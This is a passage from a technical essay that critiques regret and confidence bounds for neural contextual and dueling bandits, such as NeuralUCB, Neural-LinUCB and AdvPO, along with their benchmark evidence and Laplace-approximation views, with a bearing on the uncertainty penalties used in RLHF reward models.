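which counts, roughly, the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix that are large compared with λ. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who prove a bound of the same form for Neural Thompson Sampling, show that d̃ stays limited if the inputs' gradient features lie near a low-dimensional subspace.

For a fully trained network, the NeuralUCB theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ

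regret ≤ 3√T · √(D + 2) · (R√(D + 2 − 2 log δ) + 2√λ·B) + 1, with D = d̃·log(1 + TK/λ)

Ignoring logarithms and the term with B, this grows as d̃√T. If d̃ stays roughly constant, the average regret per round falls towards zero.

In absolute terms, the bound can exceed the largest possible loss. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds with four actions, R = 0.5, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the smallest value the theorem allows with this λ, and every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the 40,000 inputs spread evenly over ten directions of gradient space, d̃ is about 8 and the bound is about 18,700. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no algorithm can lose more than 1 per round, or 10,000 in total. The bound drops below the limit of 1 per round only after about 46,000 rounds. If all the inputs in the 10,000-round example are instead at right angles to one another, d̃ is about 2,600 and the bound exceeds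 4 million.

In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) prove that the regret bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling can grow at least in proportion to T. A large eigenvalue raises D, while a small one raises B if the reward has a component along its eigenvector. If the reward function has a component of fixed size along every eigenvector, no set of eigenvalues keeps both D and B small, and the bounds are at least proportional to T. The algorithms' actual regret may be far lower than these bounds.

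### Tighter bounds for the full gradient

D enters the NeuralUCB regret bound twice, through the sum of the widths and through the radius. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022) explain in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* that, for ReLU networks whose inputs can lie anywhere on a sphere in d dimensions, the best known upper bound on D grows as T^((d−1)/d). The regret bound multiplies this by √T, so it grows at least as fast as T when d is 2 or more.

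As Salgia and colleagues recount, Kassraie and Krause removed one of the two factors of √D in 2022 with an algorithm called SupNeuralUCB. It adapts a construction that Chu and colleagues introduced for linear bandits, which sorts the rounds into groups so that the choices within a group don't depend on the noise in that group's rewards. With such independence, a smaller radius is enough. Salgia and colleagues prove one for a wide, fully trained network, which for λ = 1 is

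B + 2R√log(1/δ)

In the ten-direction example, this gives 2.7, against 5.7 for the NeuralUCB radius.

The smaller radius is valid for preference data collected in a single batch, which meet the independence condition, but it can hold only for one input at a time. In a linear model with d features, the largest ratio of error to width over all inputs grows as √d, so a radius that doesn't depend on d cannot cover every input. This matters for a reward model because a policy in training searches for the inputs where the reward model errs most. Covering a million candidate responses at once means dividing δ by a million, which raises the radius from 2.7 to 5.1 and removes most of the gain from using the smaller radius.

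Salgia and colleagues also replace ReLU with smoother activation functions of the form max(0, u)^s, which makes the NTK's eigenvalues fall faster and so lowers D. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, uses both upper and lower confidence bounds because "Sup"-type algorithms explore too much in practice.

Deb and colleagues' NeuSquareCB replaces confidence bounds with random action selection, in which an action's probability falls as its predicted reward drops further below the best prediction. Its regret depends on how well the network predicts over the run. They add a small random perturbation to the predictions and prove that the excess squared error then grows only as log T. The result doesn't involve d̃ or a precision matrix.

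The table compares the growth of the four bounds for inputs with 20 dimensions, the number in Zhou and colleagues' synthetic tests, ignoring logarithms.

| Algorithm | Growth of the regret bound | Increase in rounds that halves the bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | T^1.45 | none does |
| SupNeuralUCB | T^0.975 | about 1 trillion times |
| NeuralGCB with s = 2 | T^0.93 | about 26,000 times |
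| NeuSquareCB | T^0.5 | 4 times |

The algorithm with the strongest guarantee thus doesn't provide an error bar. A bandit algorithm can do without one because it only has to choose good actions, but pessimistic training against a reward model needs one.

### Neural-LinUCB and the bias in the final weights

In each round, the Neural-LinUCB algorithm of Xu and colleagues takes the action with the highest e(x)ᵀŵ + α·√(e(x)ᵀA⁻¹e(x)), then updates A and the ridge estimate ŵ with the new embedding and reward. After a fixed number of rounds, it retrains the earlier layers by gradient descent, starting from their original random weights.

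The proof starts from a decomposition like the one for NeuralUCB. For every input in the run,

r(x) = e(x)ᵀw⋆ + q(x), with q(x) = h₀(x)ᵀ(v⋆ − v₀)

Here v₀ contains the initial weights below the final layer, h₀(x) is the gradient of the initial network's output with respect to those weights, and v⋆ is another quantity introduced for the proof. The remainder q(x) is the part of the true reward that is not captured by applying w⋆ to the current embedding.

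Putting labels of this form into the ridge solution gives

ŵ − w⋆ = A⁻¹Σ eᵢεᵢ − λA⁻¹w⋆ + A⁻¹Σ eᵢq(xᵢ)

The usual radius covers the noise and penalty terms. The last term is a bias that comes from fitting the final-layer weights to q using the embeddings. Xu and colleagues' Lemma A.4 bounds the distance between ŵ and w⋆ only after subtracting this bias, which cannot be computed because q is unknown.

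For a new input, the error outside the usual confidence bound is the difference between q(x) and the value that ridge regression on the embeddings predicts for it. This equals

(h₀ − H₀c)ᵀ(v⋆ − v₀)

where c holds the coefficients that best rebuild the new embedding from the training embeddings, and the columns of H₀ are the training inputs' h₀ vectors. Its size is at most |h₀ − H₀c| times the length of v⋆ − v₀. The first factor is the mismatch that the final-layer width leaves out, here at the initial weights, so the proof runs into the same representation uncertainty.

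A wider network doesn't make q small. The gradient grows as √m while the distance from v₀ to v⋆ shrinks as 1/√m, so Xu and colleagues' bound on q stays the same at every width. Their proof instead compares the best action with the chosen one and argues that the bias nearly cancels. The embeddings start at zero, and in a wide network training moves them so little that two actions' embeddings differ by an amount of order m^(−1/6). Over T rounds, this gives

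regret ≲ d√T + ℓ·L³·d^(5/2)·E·T / m^(1/6)

up to constants and logarithms, where d is the number of embedding entries. E measures the gap between the network's predictions and the true rewards over the run, and ℓ comes from a smoothness assumption. If E and the other factors stay bounded, the second term falls to √T only when m is at least T³. The experiments had 15,000 rounds, for which T³ is about 3·10¹², and 2,000 units per layer. At that width m^(−1/6) is 0.28, so the second term is 0.28T even with every other factor set to 1.

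The smoothness assumption is a more serious problem. It bounds the difference between the embedding's gradients at two inputs by ℓ times the distance between the inputs, and the proof needs this bound to show that q is nearly equal for two actions. But the theorem also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix is at least λ₀, so the h₀ vectors of any two inputs must be at least about √(2λ₀m) apart. Both assumptions can hold only if ℓ grows as √m, and the regret bound then contains a term of order T at every width. If ℓ stayed constant, the same inequalities would make all the actions in a round almost equally good, and choosing at random would work nearly as well. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that exploring in the final layer is enough.

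### The dropped term in the reward-model bound

Zhang, Ton and colleagues carry this argument over to reward models to justify AdvPO, their method of training a policy against the least favourable final weights. Their Theorem 3.1 says that for an infinitely wide network with a positive definite NTK matrix,

|r⋆(x) − r̂(x)| ≤ b·√(e(x)ᵀM⁻¹e(x)) + constant

where r⋆ is the true reward, r̂ the estimate and M the precision matrix of the embeddings. The proof writes the true reward as e(x)ᵀw⋆ + q(x), as Xu and colleagues do, and bounds |q(x)| by the constant. Zhang, Ton and colleagues then omit the constant when comparing responses, since it is the same for all of them.

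The same constant C bounds |q(x)| for every response, but q(x) itself can vary between responses. One response may have q = C and another q = −C. If their embeddings are identical, they get the same score and the same confidence width, although their true rewards differ by 2C. Dropping C preserves the ranking of responses by the upper limit on their error, but that ranking need not match the ranking by actual error. Making the network infinitely wide doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues' bound on q does not shrink with the network width m and grows with the number of embedding entries.

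The remainder also affects the training labels, but the proof omits this effect. The confidence region for ŵ comes from a theorem that assumes the choice probabilities depend only on e(x)ᵀw⋆. If the true rewards include q(x), the region needs a correction like the one in Lemma A.4. In a simplified example with direct reward labels, suppose 9,999 training responses share the one-entry embedding 1 and have q = 0.5, and a new response has the same embedding but q = −0.5. With λ = 1, R = 0.5, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the error bound for the new response is 0.03, but the actual error is about 1. More data of the same kind would narrow the bound further without reducing the error.

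Dropping q would be harmless if a linear function of the embedding could reproduce it on both the training responses and the new ones. Zhang, Ton and colleagues offer evidence for something close to this. They cite studies in which retraining only the final layer on better data repaired a network that had learned spurious correlations, which suggests that the embedding already contained the necessary information. This evidence supports the final-layer width better than the theorem does, but it comes from the kinds of input used in those studies, and a policy being optimised may produce quite different ones.

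The assumption about the initial weights fits reward models badly. The proof assumes they are drawn from a normal distribution and lets the width go to infinity, whereas the reward models in the paper start from a fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Ton and colleagues point to earlier work that applied NTK theory to language models under similar assumptions. One can still linearise a pretrained network around its starting weights, and the approximation may be good if fine-tuning changes them little. But the results about random weights don't guarantee this, so the approximation has to be checked for the network in question.

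### Single responses and differences

Because M counts chosen and rejected responses separately, a step of the proof fails. To compare a candidate w with w⋆, the proof uses a sum over both responses in every pair. Since the two choice probabilities in a pair add up to 1, the sum reduces to

G(w) = Σ (P_w − P_w⋆)(e_c − e_r)

where e_c and e_r are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and P is the probability of the recorded choice under each set of weights. Now move w away from w⋆ in a direction in which the two responses of every pair agree. G stays at zero, because no choice probability changes. The next inequality in the proof says that the distance from w to w⋆, measured with M, is at most a multiple of the size of G. That distance keeps growing, so the inequality is false.

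Suppose 100 training pairs all have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), with λ = 1. Both responses have the same first entry, so the choices contain no information about its weight. For two new responses that differ by 1 in only that entry, M gives a width of 0.10, while a precision matrix of differences gives 1.00. AdvPO's final objective compares the policy's average embedding with that of reference responses, but it measures the difference with M, so it can also understate the uncertainty. This would matter if, for example, both responses in each training pair had a similar tone and the policy then learned to change the tone.

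*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds the bound from differences between pairs of actions. In a dueling bandit, the algorithm picks two actions per round and learns only which one a person prefers. The paper's algorithm first picks the action with the highest predicted reward, then the action with the highest upper bound relative to the first. The feature vector for a pair is g(x; θ₀) − g(x′; θ₀), and the precision matrix adds up the outer products of these differences. Theorem 1 bounds the error in the reward gap between two actions, but not the error in either reward alone, because comparisons can support only a bound on the gap.

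Choices contain less information than numerical rewards, so the radius includes the factor 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible reward gaps. Verma and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, so gaps reach at most 2 and the factor is about 9.5. If gaps could reach 6, the factor would be about 400, because choices that are almost certain reveal little about the size of the gap. The effective dimension also covers all pairs of available actions, which is why Verma and colleagues expect their regret bound to be worse than NeuralUCB's.

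Using differences removes the error in AdvPO's matrix, and using the full gradient removes the need to drop q. The theorem still requires a very wide network that starts from random weights. The regret proof needs the approximation error to fall to order 1/T, which requires the width m to grow roughly as T¹⁴.

Later papers relax other conditions. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) again uses a final-layer bound, and trains the network using an estimate of how noisy each comparison is. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) allows preference labels to arrive late and proves a confidence ellipsoid for gradient differences at the initial weights, which again holds only for sufficiently wide networks.

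Verma and colleagues suggest that their theorem also guarantees the quality of reward models in RLHF. The theorem covers the actions available during the T rounds, and both the required width and the effective dimension grow with the number of these actions. A bandit with five actions per round has relatively few, but for a language model the theorem would have to cover every response that the policy might write during training.

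## What the bandit benchmarks showed

The theorems cover networks far wider than anyone trains, so only experiments can show whether either bound leads to good decisions in practice. Many of these experiments use contextual bandits, where a single number, the regret, measures an algorithm's performance. The experiments gave final-layer methods a good reputation. A direct comparison in 2020 appeared to show that these methods also beat full-gradient ones, but the algorithms it compared differed in more than their features.

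### Final-layer uncertainty on real datasets

Riquelme and colleagues ran more than 50 versions of bandit algorithms on eight real datasets. In four of the datasets, the algorithm guesses the class of an item and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Statlog, for example, contains readings from a space shuttle, and Covertype describes patches of forest. In the other four, the size of the reward varies. Eating a poisonous mushroom gives a reward of -35 half of the time, and recommending a joke earns the rating the user gave it.

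Nearly all the neural methods used the same kind of network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and one output per action, and typically retrained it every 20 rounds. The researchers repeated each run 50 times, reordering the contexts each time. They reported regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing actions at random.

A bandit algorithm can't normally try out many settings on the problem it faces, because it loses reward with every trial. Riquelme and colleagues therefore tested most methods in three versions, one with settings they guessed to be reasonable, one tuned on the Mushroom dataset and one tuned on Statlog. The three versions of NeuralLinear had mean ranks of 22.0, 22.4 and 17.4, the last of which was the best of any neural method. Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, which uses no network, had the best mean rank overall, 13.9.

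The table gives regret for three methods with their untuned settings. The greedy network always takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

| Dataset | Linear regression | NeuralLinear | Greedy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2.4 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Statlog | 7.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Covertype | 34.0 | 29.9 | 27.7 |
| Financial | 5.7 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Jester (jokes) | 61.9 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
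| Adult | 76.8 | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| Song | 86.1 | 95.2 | 91.6 |
| Census | 32.6 | 55.3 | 38.6 |

Both networks beat a linear model of the raw inputs on Statlog and Covertype, where the linear model isn't flexible enough. On most of the other datasets a linear model is good enough, and learning a representation only adds error.

The greedy network beat NeuralLinear on five of the eight real datasets, but its published mean rank, 28.7, is worse than NeuralLinear's. The difference comes from two runs of an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, which must be included for the published averages to match the regret tables. Over the eight real datasets alone, the greedy network has the better mean rank, 24.9 compared with 26.1 for NeuralLinear. NeuralLinear still ranks better in both tuned versions, with mean ranks of 27.0 against 29.5 under the Mushroom settings and 19.3 against 29.1 under the Statlog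 settings. The real datasets therefore give some support to final-layer exploration, but less than the published ranks suggest.

Exploration hardly helps on some of these problems. On Song and Census, a linear model with no explicit exploration had the lowest regret of any method. Riquelme and colleagues concluded that, for neural networks, the randomness of stochastic gradient descent often provides enough exploration.

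### The wheel bandit

Riquelme and colleagues built the wheel bandit to control how much exploration a problem needs. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four give 1.0 inside a circle of radius δ. Outside that circle, one of the four gives 50, depending on the quadrant. As δ grows, contexts where a reward of 50 is available become rarer, and an algorithm that settles on the safe action early may never observe that reward.

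| δ | Contexts where an action pays 50 | NeuralLinear | Linear regression | Noisy training (SGFS) | Greedy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 25.1 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 44.9 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 4.3 | 5.3 | 19.3 | 89.9 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 11.4 | 10.7 | 25.6 | 104.7 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 52.6 | 57.9 | 45.6 | 104.2 |

The greedy network seems to have failed because it got stuck on the safe action. At δ = 0.99, always taking that action loses 48.8 in 2% of the rounds, or about 0.97 per round. Random choice loses about 0.94 per round, since it sometimes picks the action that pays 50. An algorithm that always takes the safe action would therefore score about 104, as the greedy network did.

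On the wheel bandit, NeuralLinear did best of the neural methods up to δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.99 it did worse than stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which adds noise to the training updates of the whole network. Riquelme and colleagues call NeuralLinear probably the best algorithm on this problem, but linear regression on the two raw coordinates did about as well at every δ. The benchmark therefore shows that an exact posterior over some linear model guides exploration well. It provides no evidence that the learned representation helped, and it doesn't test whether ignoring representation uncertainty is safe, because the two raw coordinates already contain everything the algorithm needs.

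The amount of exploration mattered as much as the method. NeuralLinear's Statlog settings start with an expected noise variance of 0.03, compared with 1.5 in the untuned version, so the algorithm's initial samples vary much less. The version with the Statlog settings had the best mean rank, and its regret on Census was 37.3, compared with 55.3 for the untuned version. But it was the worst version on the wheel bandit with δ = 0.9, where exploration was essential. Its regret there was 21.9, compared with 4.3 for the untuned version.

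### Half-trained error bars

Riquelme and colleagues suggest that NeuralLinear did better than methods that put a distribution over every weight because it separates learning the representation from estimating the uncertainty. NeuralLinear computes its posterior over the final weights with a formula, so the posterior is exact for the current embedding after every round. Variational inference instead learns a mean and a variance for each weight by gradient descent, and an online algorithm has to act before this training has converged. A half-trained variance can lead to bad choices, which then determine which data the algorithm sees.

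An experiment on a linear model tested this explanation by comparing variational inference trained by gradient descent with the exact solution of the same approximation. Longer training lowered the regret, but the exact solution always did better. The number of training steps also mattered far more than the difference between the approximation and the true posterior. This is good evidence that incomplete training caused the poor results, at least for variational inference, which ranked between 34 and 40 on average.

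The benchmark study did not test the full-gradient width, so its results are not evidence against that method. NeuralUCB computes this width from a formula, without a second round of training, and in this sense it separates prediction from uncertainty just as NeuralLinear does. We can therefore infer little from the poor results of variational inference about how NeuralUCB would have ranked.

### NeuralUCB's own tests

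Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on three artificial reward functions and four classification datasets. The artificial problems had 20-dimensional inputs, four actions per round and 10,000 rounds. The expected reward was a quadratic function of the input in two of them and a cosine in the third, with added noise of standard deviation 1. The datasets were Covertype, Magic, Statlog and MNIST (images of handwritten digits), with 15,000 rounds each. All results are averages over 10 runs.

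NeuralUCB had substantially lower regret than linear UCB, which failed on nearly every problem. It also beat a kernel method with a standard kernel. An ensemble of ten networks trained on resampled data came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets.

Neural ε-Greedy is the most informative baseline for judging the confidence width. It uses the same network and training as NeuralUCB but replaces the confidence bonus with a small probability ε of acting at random. Its regret was lower than linear UCB's but higher than NeuralUCB's. Zhou and colleagues picked the best ε from a grid that went down to 0.001, or about 15 random actions in 15,000 rounds, so the grid included nearly greedy choice. Exploring with the gradient bonus therefore worked better than exploring at random.

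NeuralUCB's advantage over the variant that keeps the initial network's gradient features is harder to interpret. That variant uses the linearised network for its predictions as well as its confidence widths, so the advantage may come from better predictions rather than better widths.

Zhou and colleagues cite NeuralLinear and describe how it differs from NeuralUCB, but none of their seven baselines was a neural-linear method. Their results therefore don't show whether NeuralUCB needed the gradients of the earlier layers or would have done as well with the embedding alone.

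The algorithm in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem in two further ways. Zhou and colleagues replaced the proved confidence radius, which sets the size of the bonus, with a constant, choosing whichever of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 gave the lowest regret on the test problem. With noise of standard deviation 1, the proved radius in the ten-direction example of the previous section would be about 10, the largest of these values. On the real datasets they also chose λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, although the theorem requires λ to be at least 1. These settings, unlike those in the 2018 study, came from repeated runs on the test problem, which a deployed bandit algorithm would not get.

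The other change was that NeuralUCB kept only the diagonal of the precision matrix Z on all four real datasets. The networks for the artificial problems had 20 hidden units and 420 weights, so Z had only 176,400 entries and the algorithm could use all of them. The networks for the real datasets had 100 hidden units. Zhou and colleagues also gave each class its own block of inputs to represent the actions, which multiplied the number of input weights by the number of classes. The resulting networks had about 2,100 weights for Magic, 5,700 for Statlog, 37,900 for Covertype and 784,100 for MNIST.

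Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits through Perturbed Rewards*, attribute the difficulty to exploring in the space of all the network's weights. Their algorithm trains the network on rewards with added random noise, then acts greedily, without using a precision matrix.

### The head-to-head test of Neural-LinUCB and NeuralUCB

In the December 2020 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues compared Neural-LinUCB with NeuralUCB, NeuralLinear and linear UCB. They used the Statlog, Magic and Covertype datasets, with 15,000 rounds and 10 repetitions. Their networks had two hidden layers and a width of 2,000, and they retrained them every 100 rounds.

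Neural-LinUCB had significantly lower regret than NeuralUCB on all three datasets, and lower regret than NeuralLinear too. All three neural methods beat linear UCB. Neural-LinUCB was also faster:

| Dataset | Neural-LinUCB | NeuralUCB | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 783 s | 19,028 s | 24 |
| Magic | 7,263 s | 18,579 s | 2.6 |
| Covertype | 3,443 s | 11,941 s | 3.5 |

These times don't reflect the use of a full precision matrix for the gradient, because NeuralUCB again used only the diagonal. They do include training, which stopped early whenever the loss levelled off. That may be why Neural-LinUCB took nine times as long on Magic as on Statlog, although the datasets have similar numbers of attributes and Magic has fewer actions.

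Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference in regret. One is that the diagonal approximation made NeuralUCB's exploration biased and inaccurate. The other is that exploring over all the weights may lead to "spurious local minima that generalize poorly to unseen data". The second reason is hard to reconcile with how NeuralUCB works, because gradient descent trains the hidden layers in both algorithms and the confidence bonus isn't part of the training loss. The bonus can affect the trained network only through its effect on which data the algorithm collects.

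Xu and colleagues do not discuss another difference that may matter more. Neural-LinUCB refits its final-layer weights after every round, while NeuralUCB predicts with a network that stays the same for 100 rounds at a time. Neural-LinUCB can therefore correct a prediction immediately, whatever the quality of its error bars. NeuralLinear also refits its final weights every round and has the same kind of embedding, but it still did worse than Neural-LinUCB. That gap must come from how the two algorithms turn uncertainty into choices or from how much they explore, not from the choice between embedding and gradient.

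All the algorithms used λ = 1 and multiplied the width by the same constant, 0.02. Sharing a constant is unfair when the widths have different scales. The embedding and the gradient have different lengths, so 0.02 can mean a lot of exploration in one algorithm and very little in another. Zhou and colleagues had tuned both λ and the constant for NeuralUCB. The constant is also far too small for a valid confidence bound, since the conditions of the NeuralUCB theorem imply a radius of at least 1, even if the rewards contain no noise.

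### How much harm a diagonal matrix does

Judging the explanation based on the diagonal requires knowing which matrix was reduced to its diagonal. An algorithm can invert only the diagonal of the precision matrix, or it can invert the full precision matrix and keep only the diagonal of the resulting covariance matrix.

With two features, λ = 1 and 99 training inputs at (1, 1), the precision matrix has 100 in both diagonal entries and 99 in the other two. The exact width is 0.10 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 1.41 at (1, −1), a direction the data do not cover. Keeping only the diagonal of the precision matrix gives a width of 0.14 at both inputs, while keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix gives 1.00 at both. Both approximations give the two inputs the same width, but the covariance version also leaves the familiar input highly uncertain, however many times the algorithm has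 seen it.

Riquelme and colleagues compared all three versions in linear models. On Statlog, regret was 7.6 with the full matrix, 7.5 with the diagonal of the precision matrix and 51.3 with the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In the same order, the figures were 34.4, 34.4 and 95.5 on Covertype and 34.6, 34.9 and 99.4 on Census, so the covariance version was hardly better than random choice on those two datasets. They attribute its poor results to exploring in too many dimensions at once and acting on implausible models.

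NeuralUCB keeps only the diagonal of Z, a precision matrix. This is the approximation that did almost no harm in the 2018 benchmarks, which counts against Xu and colleagues' explanation.

But the 2018 result may not carry over to gradient features. The linear models had between 9 and 389 features and thousands of rounds of data, or at least 170 rounds per feature. In Xu and colleagues' network, even the nine attributes of Statlog lead to 36,000 weights below the final layer, more than twice the number of rounds. Suppose n training inputs all have the same gradient feature, which has length 1 and p equal entries. At another such input, the exact width with λ = 1 is

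1/√(1 + n)

while the diagonal of the precision matrix gives

1/√(1 + n/p)

After 15,000 rounds, the full-matrix version would assign the most familiar input possible about 0.8% of its initial uncertainty, with either nine or 36,000 features. The diagonal version would assign it about 2% with nine features and 84% with 36,000.

This case is extreme because in a real network some entries of the gradient are much larger than others, and their uncertainty falls faster. But if the data barely change the diagonal, the width is roughly the length of the gradient, so NeuralUCB gives its largest bonus to the actions with the longest gradients instead of the ones it has tried least.

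The choice of λ can prevent this. In the same example with λ = 0.0001, the diagonal width falls from 100 to about 1.5 over the run, a factor of 65. Its absolute size doesn't matter much if one also tunes the constant in front of it. Zhou and colleagues included λ = 0.0001 in their grid, whereas Xu and colleagues fixed λ at 1 for all algorithms. So the diagonal could have hurt NeuralUCB after all, but probably together with a λ that didn't suit it.

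A fair test would use one network, one training schedule and one rule for predicting rewards, and would change only the confidence width, with λ and the constant tuned separately for each. It would use the full matrix for both, which is feasible for small networks. Neither comparison comes close to this. The 2020 result shows that Neural-LinUCB takes little compute and has low regret on three datasets, but not that the gradients of the earlier layers are useless for exploration.

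A better-controlled comparison would be more useful than additional datasets of the same kind. Benchmarks often reuse the same few classification problems. The Neural Bandits software library, for example, benchmarks NeuralLinear, Neural Thompson Sampling and NeuralUCB on Covertype, Statlog and MNIST, with 20,480 random samples from each. All of these problems present contexts in random order from one fixed dataset, so later inputs resemble past ones. The final-layer and full-gradient confidence widths should differ most on inputs that resemble past ones in the final-layer embedding but not in earlier layers, and a shuffled dataset may contain few of those.

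### Regret and the accuracy of an error bar

*Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation* (2024) notes that modern networks' uncertainty estimates can be inaccurate, which would make a UCB algorithm's bonuses unreliable. Like the earlier papers, it compares algorithms by regret, which measures this inaccuracy only indirectly.

Suppose action A's estimated and true rewards are both 0.6, and its error bar is zero. Action B has an estimated reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 0.3. If B's error bar is also zero, it fails to cover B's true reward, but an optimistic algorithm still picks A, the better action. If B's error bar is 0.25, it covers the true reward but raises B's upper bound to 0.65, so the algorithm picks B and gets 0.3 less reward than it would with the error bar that failed to cover.

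A less accurate error bar can lead to lower regret in real experiments too. On the Financial dataset, Riquelme and colleagues measured a regret of 7.3 with the exact posterior of a linear model and 4.6 with an approximation that kept only the diagonal of its precision matrix. The diagonal version also did better in a simulation with 20 actions and truly linear rewards, where the exact posterior was correct by construction.

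An approximate posterior can also match the exact one closely while the algorithm performs badly. Riquelme and colleagues point out that an algorithm can get stuck on one poor action and collect plenty of data about it, losing a great deal of reward. Given the same data, the approximate and exact posteriors then agree closely, since both are narrow for that action and wide for the others. They also ran algorithms with an exact and an approximate posterior side by side. The two posteriors differed more when each algorithm collected its own data than when both used the data collected with the exact posterior.

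High regret is informative when its cause is clear. For example, the greedy network scored poorly on the wheel bandit because its choices didn't account for the possibility that a rarely tried action might be excellent. Low regret shows that the error bars ranked actions well enough for the choices that came up, but not that the true reward lies within them, especially if the researcher chose their size to minimise regret.

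### Exploring online and penalising a fixed reward model

A bandit algorithm observes the reward of every action it takes, so it can correct some of its errors as it runs. A fixed reward model keeps its errors, so the errors that do the most harm are different in the two settings.

Suppose the best known option has a true reward of 0.6, which the model estimates correctly. Another option has a true reward of 0.3 but an estimate of 0.9, and all error bars are wrongly zero. A bandit algorithm picks the overrated option, observes rewards of around 0.3, and lowers its estimate at the next retraining. If it retrains every 100 rounds, it loses (0.6 − 0.3) × 100 = 30 units of reward. By contrast, a policy trained against the fixed reward model moves towards the overrated option and stays there.

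Suppose instead that the other option is underrated, with a true reward of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.2. With an error bar of zero, a greedy bandit algorithm may never try it. If it never does, it loses 0.3 × 15,000 = 4,500 units of reward over 15,000 rounds, 150 times the loss from the overrated option. Scores on bandit benchmarks therefore suffer mainly when error bars are too narrow on underrated actions. A pessimistic penalty can't help with underrated actions, because subtracting an error bar never raises a score. The penalty is meant to guard against overrated responses, and a bandit algorithm finds most of these by trying them.

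Another difference is that the precision matrix grows with every choice in a bandit problem, but with a fixed reward model it stays constant while the policy moves away from the training data. The confidence widths must then be right for inputs unlike the training data, with no new data to correct them.

Finally, a policy searches through far more options than the 2018 datasets offered, which was at most 14 actions. If the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 14 errors averages 1.7 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of a million averages 4.9. Error bars that are good enough for choosing among 14 actions may therefore be too narrow for the responses a policy finds by optimisation.

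## Tests on prediction tasks outside bandits

In a supervised test, researchers can train one network on a fixed dataset, compute both widths and check which better predicts the network's errors. Unlike in a bandit, neither width influences the training data. Most such studies come from the literature on Bayesian neural networks, where the two widths appear as versions of the Laplace approximation.

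### From the Laplace approximation to the two widths

The Laplace approximation describes uncertainty about a network's weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. A weight gets a small variance if changing it would raise the training loss steeply. The precision matrix of this distribution is H + λI, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss and λ comes from the penalty on large weights. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, derive the error bars by replacing the network with its linearised version, whose prediction at x has the variance

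g(x)ᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g(x)

For squared error with a noise variance of 1, H is the sum of the outer products of the training gradients. H + λI then equals Z, so the standard deviation is the full-gradient width. In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) apply the approximation only to the last layer and treat the embedding as fixed. The embedding then replaces the gradient in the formula, so the standard deviation is the final-layer width.

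With other losses, examples have unequal weights. For a yes-or-no label, each outer product has the weight p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. An example that the network predicts with 99% confidence therefore has about 1/25 the weight of one it predicts with 50% confidence.

The error bars also depend heavily on λ. Antorán and colleagues choose it by maximising the model evidence, the probability that the linearised model assigns to the training labels before fitting them. The same method can set a separate λ for each layer, which gives an estimate of how much to trust the representation relative to the final weights.

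Networks with normalisation layers need these separate values. If a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix, doubling the matrix leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the gradients with respect to its weights, which quarters their contribution to the NTK. With one λ for all weights, the full-gradient width therefore depends on the arbitrary scale of the matrix. Antorán and colleagues prove that choosing separate penalties by their method removes this dependence. The final-layer width doesn't depend on this scale, because rescaling the earlier weights leaves the embedding unchanged.

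### Model fit in untrained networks

Wilson and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of the two widths. Their theory uses the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the model evidence. For n training labels y and a kernel matrix K, it is

F = ½λ·yᵀ(K + λτI)⁻¹y + ½ log det(K + λτI) − (n/2) log(λ/2π)

where τ is the assumed variance of the label noise. Lower values mean a better fit. Wilson and colleagues justify this measure partly by a known equivalence: the evidence amounts to an exhaustive form of cross-validation, which scores a model on data held out from the training set.

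They use random matrix theory to compute F for randomly initialised networks. As the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of units per layer grow in fixed proportions, the distribution of K's eigenvalues approaches a predictable limit, and F per example approaches a value that can be calculated. The theorem requires a smooth activation function and nearly orthogonal inputs. It also assumes that the labels are drawn from a standard normal distribution, independently of one another and of the inputs.

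There is nothing to learn from such labels, so the best possible F per example is (1 + log 2π)/2, or about 1.42, which a model achieves by treating the labels as noise with a variance of 1. When the input dimension and the layers are much larger than the dataset, both kernels reach this value at the right λ. For the final-layer kernel, that λ gives a prior variance of 1 − τ, which adds to the assumed noise variance τ to give 1.

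Wilson and colleagues summarise their theory as finding no specific regime in which the last layer fits worse, despite the exception already mentioned, when examples far outnumber units. There, F for the final-layer kernel approaches

½(1/τ − log(1/τ) + log 2π)

which is 4.8 for τ = 0.1 and 497 for τ = 0.001. The full-gradient kernel can still reach 1.42. This regime is common in practice. As Wilson and colleagues note, the image network ResNet50 has 2,048 final features and about 626 times as many training images in the ImageNet dataset.

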